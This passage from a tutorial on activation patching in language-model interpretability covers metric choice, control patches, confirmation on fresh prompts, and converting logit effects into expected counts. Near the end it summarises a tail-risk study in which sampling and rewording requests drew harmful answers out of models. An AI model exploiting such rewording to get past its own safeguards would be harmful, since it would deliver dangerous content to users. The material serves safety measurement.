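In the "rust" case, the two matched logit differences should be the basis for choosing which components to follow up. Their averages over prompts are not enough, because a mean effect of 0.3 over 50 pairs could be 0.3 on every pair, or 3 on five pairs and 0 on the rest. The second pattern might come from a head that responds only to "welder". Plotting a dot for each pair, with the mean and median marked, would distinguish the two patterns.

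### 6. Read the disagreements

When metrics disagree, the pattern often points to the cause.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability rises, but the matched logit differences stay flat | The dominant token fell, all the logits moved closer together, or rare words rose as a group | Check the dominant token's logit, then repeat the patch with the final normalisation fixed |
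| Logit difference rises because the comparison token fell | The component suppresses that word, or the patch damaged the run | Use the other comparison token, then patch from unrelated prompts |
| Probability stays flat, but log-odds changes a lot | The target started near zero | Check the matched logit differences, then work out how often the target would appear |
| Recovery score is large, but the gap is tiny | Division magnified a small effect or a rounding error | Read the effect in logits, then divide the average effect by the average gap |
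| Mean is large, but the median is near zero | The component matters on only a few prompts | Look for a word or sentence form that those prompts share |

More than one row can apply to the same patch. If patch B also came from a prompt with a tiny gap, its log-probability score would be both unspecific and inflated.

The third pattern is common in real data. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) studies how models judge whether actions are morally acceptable, and on 59% of its examples the probability of "Acceptable" is below 0.1. The paper calls shifts in probability negligible on these examples and instead measures the log of the total probability of four approving words divided by that of four disapproving ones. This is sensible for the smallest probabilities, but "negligible" is too strong for the others. A rise of 1 in log-odds takes a probability of 0.0001 to only 0.00027, but takes 0.09 to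 0.21.

### 7. Patch from unrelated prompts

A patch can raise a rare token's score just by disturbing the model. To test for this, the researcher copies the same component's activation from a prompt unrelated to the hypothesis. For "rust", this could be a sentence of the same form about a nurse or a lawyer. If patch A adds 1.5 to the matched logit differences and the unrelated patches add between −0.2 and 0.2, the effect depends on what the mechanic prompt contains.

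*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), a study of prompts that override a word's usual meaning, ran 50 such controls on each model, patching in activations from randomly chosen other items. In every model, the matched patch recovered more than any of the 50 controls. This comparison is more convincing than a comparison with zero, because it shows how large an effect an arbitrary patch can have.

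A control can work as well as the real patch without indicating damage. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) studied prompts in which the model has to continue a rule for three-token patterns, such as repeating the first token at the end. Wessel patched activations from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one. In Llama 3.1-8B, patching the heads thought to carry the rule raised accuracy to 83% whether or not the two prompts shared tokens. The prompts followed the same rule even when their tokens differed, so these heads probably represent the rule and not the tokens. In Gemma 2-2B, patching from a prompt with different tokens had only about two thirds of the effect of patching from one with shared tokens. Wessel also patched into a prompt with no examples, where accuracy was 56% with the circuit's heads but stayed below 1% with random heads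 from outside the circuit.

A control prompt must lack the feature under study. A sentence about a welder would be a poor control for the sentence about the mechanic, because both suggest metal, but it would make a good replication.

Some methods train a direction in the activations to have a large effect, then copy only the part of the activation along that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz show why such an effect needs another control, copying the whole activation at the same place. In *CausalGym*'s published results, the trained method typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. The excess arises when the rest of the activation would have pushed the output back, and training can favor directions where this happens. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that the direction was trained to match the whole activation's effect rather than maximize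 its own, most of the excess disappeared. So if a trained direction adds 4 to the difference between "rust" and "rot" and the whole activation adds 1.5, the larger effect is not stronger evidence about that component.

### 8. Confirm on new prompts

Exploration selects the highest scores from a long list, so some of them will be high by chance. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* counts an effect as significant if its 95% interval excludes zero, without correcting for the number of layers. If none of the model's 36 layers had any effect, about two would still pass on average. Testing the chosen components on prompts that were not used to choose them avoids this problem. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* did this 200 times, choosing the best place to patch on some items and measuring the effect of patching there on the others.

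Confirmatory patching then tests the proposed circuit as a whole. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend noising every component outside the circuit, on a wide range of prompts, and checking that the behaviour persists. The choice of metric still matters for "rust" at this stage, although they think it generally matters less because the answer is close to yes or no and all the metrics should agree. Accuracy stays at zero for "rust", and a probability of 0.002 looks much like 0.0001 on most plots. The researcher therefore has to set a pass mark in logits beforehand, such as "rust" keeping at least 80% of its advantage of 3.00 over both comparison tokens.

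Passing is not conclusive, because the circuit may omit helpful and harmful components whose effects cancel out. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), evidence is strong when patching restores the behaviour, disabling the circuit destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

The new prompts should include new sentence forms. Wu and colleagues found that circuits for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. New samples from the same source can also change the result. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), pairs of circuits from resampled prompts shared on average 56% of the connections found in either circuit. That paper found paraphrasing less disruptive than resampling, so the importance of templates probably varies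 with the task and the method. Both papers used gradient estimates to find circuits, and exact patching may be more stable.

### 9. Translate logits into occurrences

To find out whether a logit effect matters for what the model writes, the researcher can multiply the target's probability by the number of samples to get the expected number of occurrences. The table shows how adding 3 to the target's logit changes that number.

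| Starting probability | Expected in 10,000 samples before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,690 |
| 0.3 | 3,000 | 8,960 |

In the invented case, the mechanic prompt would produce "rust" about 20 times in 10,000 samples and the teacher prompt about once. Noising is the better way to measure how much the output depends on one component because it starts from the mechanic prompt. Removing a 1.5-logit contribution there would cut the expected number from 20 to between 4 and 5.

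Whether the difference matters depends on how often the model runs and how much harm each occurrence does. Nineteen extra uses of "rust" in 10,000 sentences are harmless, but nineteen extra sets of dangerous instructions might not be. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer once in a million queries. At a million queries a day, it would average one harmful answer a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, since some days have several and others none. The paper approximates that chance by the expected number of harmful answers, which works only when that number is well below 1.

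Looking only at the model's top choice can hide these risks. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% produced at least one harmful answer.

Sampling is an inefficient way to measure rare events. An event with a probability of 0.0001 needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of appearing at least once, and ten occurrences in 10,000 samples are compatible with a true rate from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Measuring the probability of a single next word requires no sampling, but for whole answers Angell and colleagues sample from a version of the model steered towards harmful behaviour. They then weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the steered one. This let them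 estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 samples.

The sampling settings also change the count. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7, a common setting, divides every logit by 0.7, which favours likely words. After the mechanic prompt, "rust" would then appear about once for every 3,500 uses of "fade", compared with once for every 300 at a temperature of 1.

A realistic estimate for "rust" would average its probability over the sentences that people actually give the model, with and without the component under study. Multiplying one prompt's probability by all of the model's traffic would be a mistake, because rewording a prompt can change the probability greatly. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4 about spreading xenophobic attitudes, it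 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.
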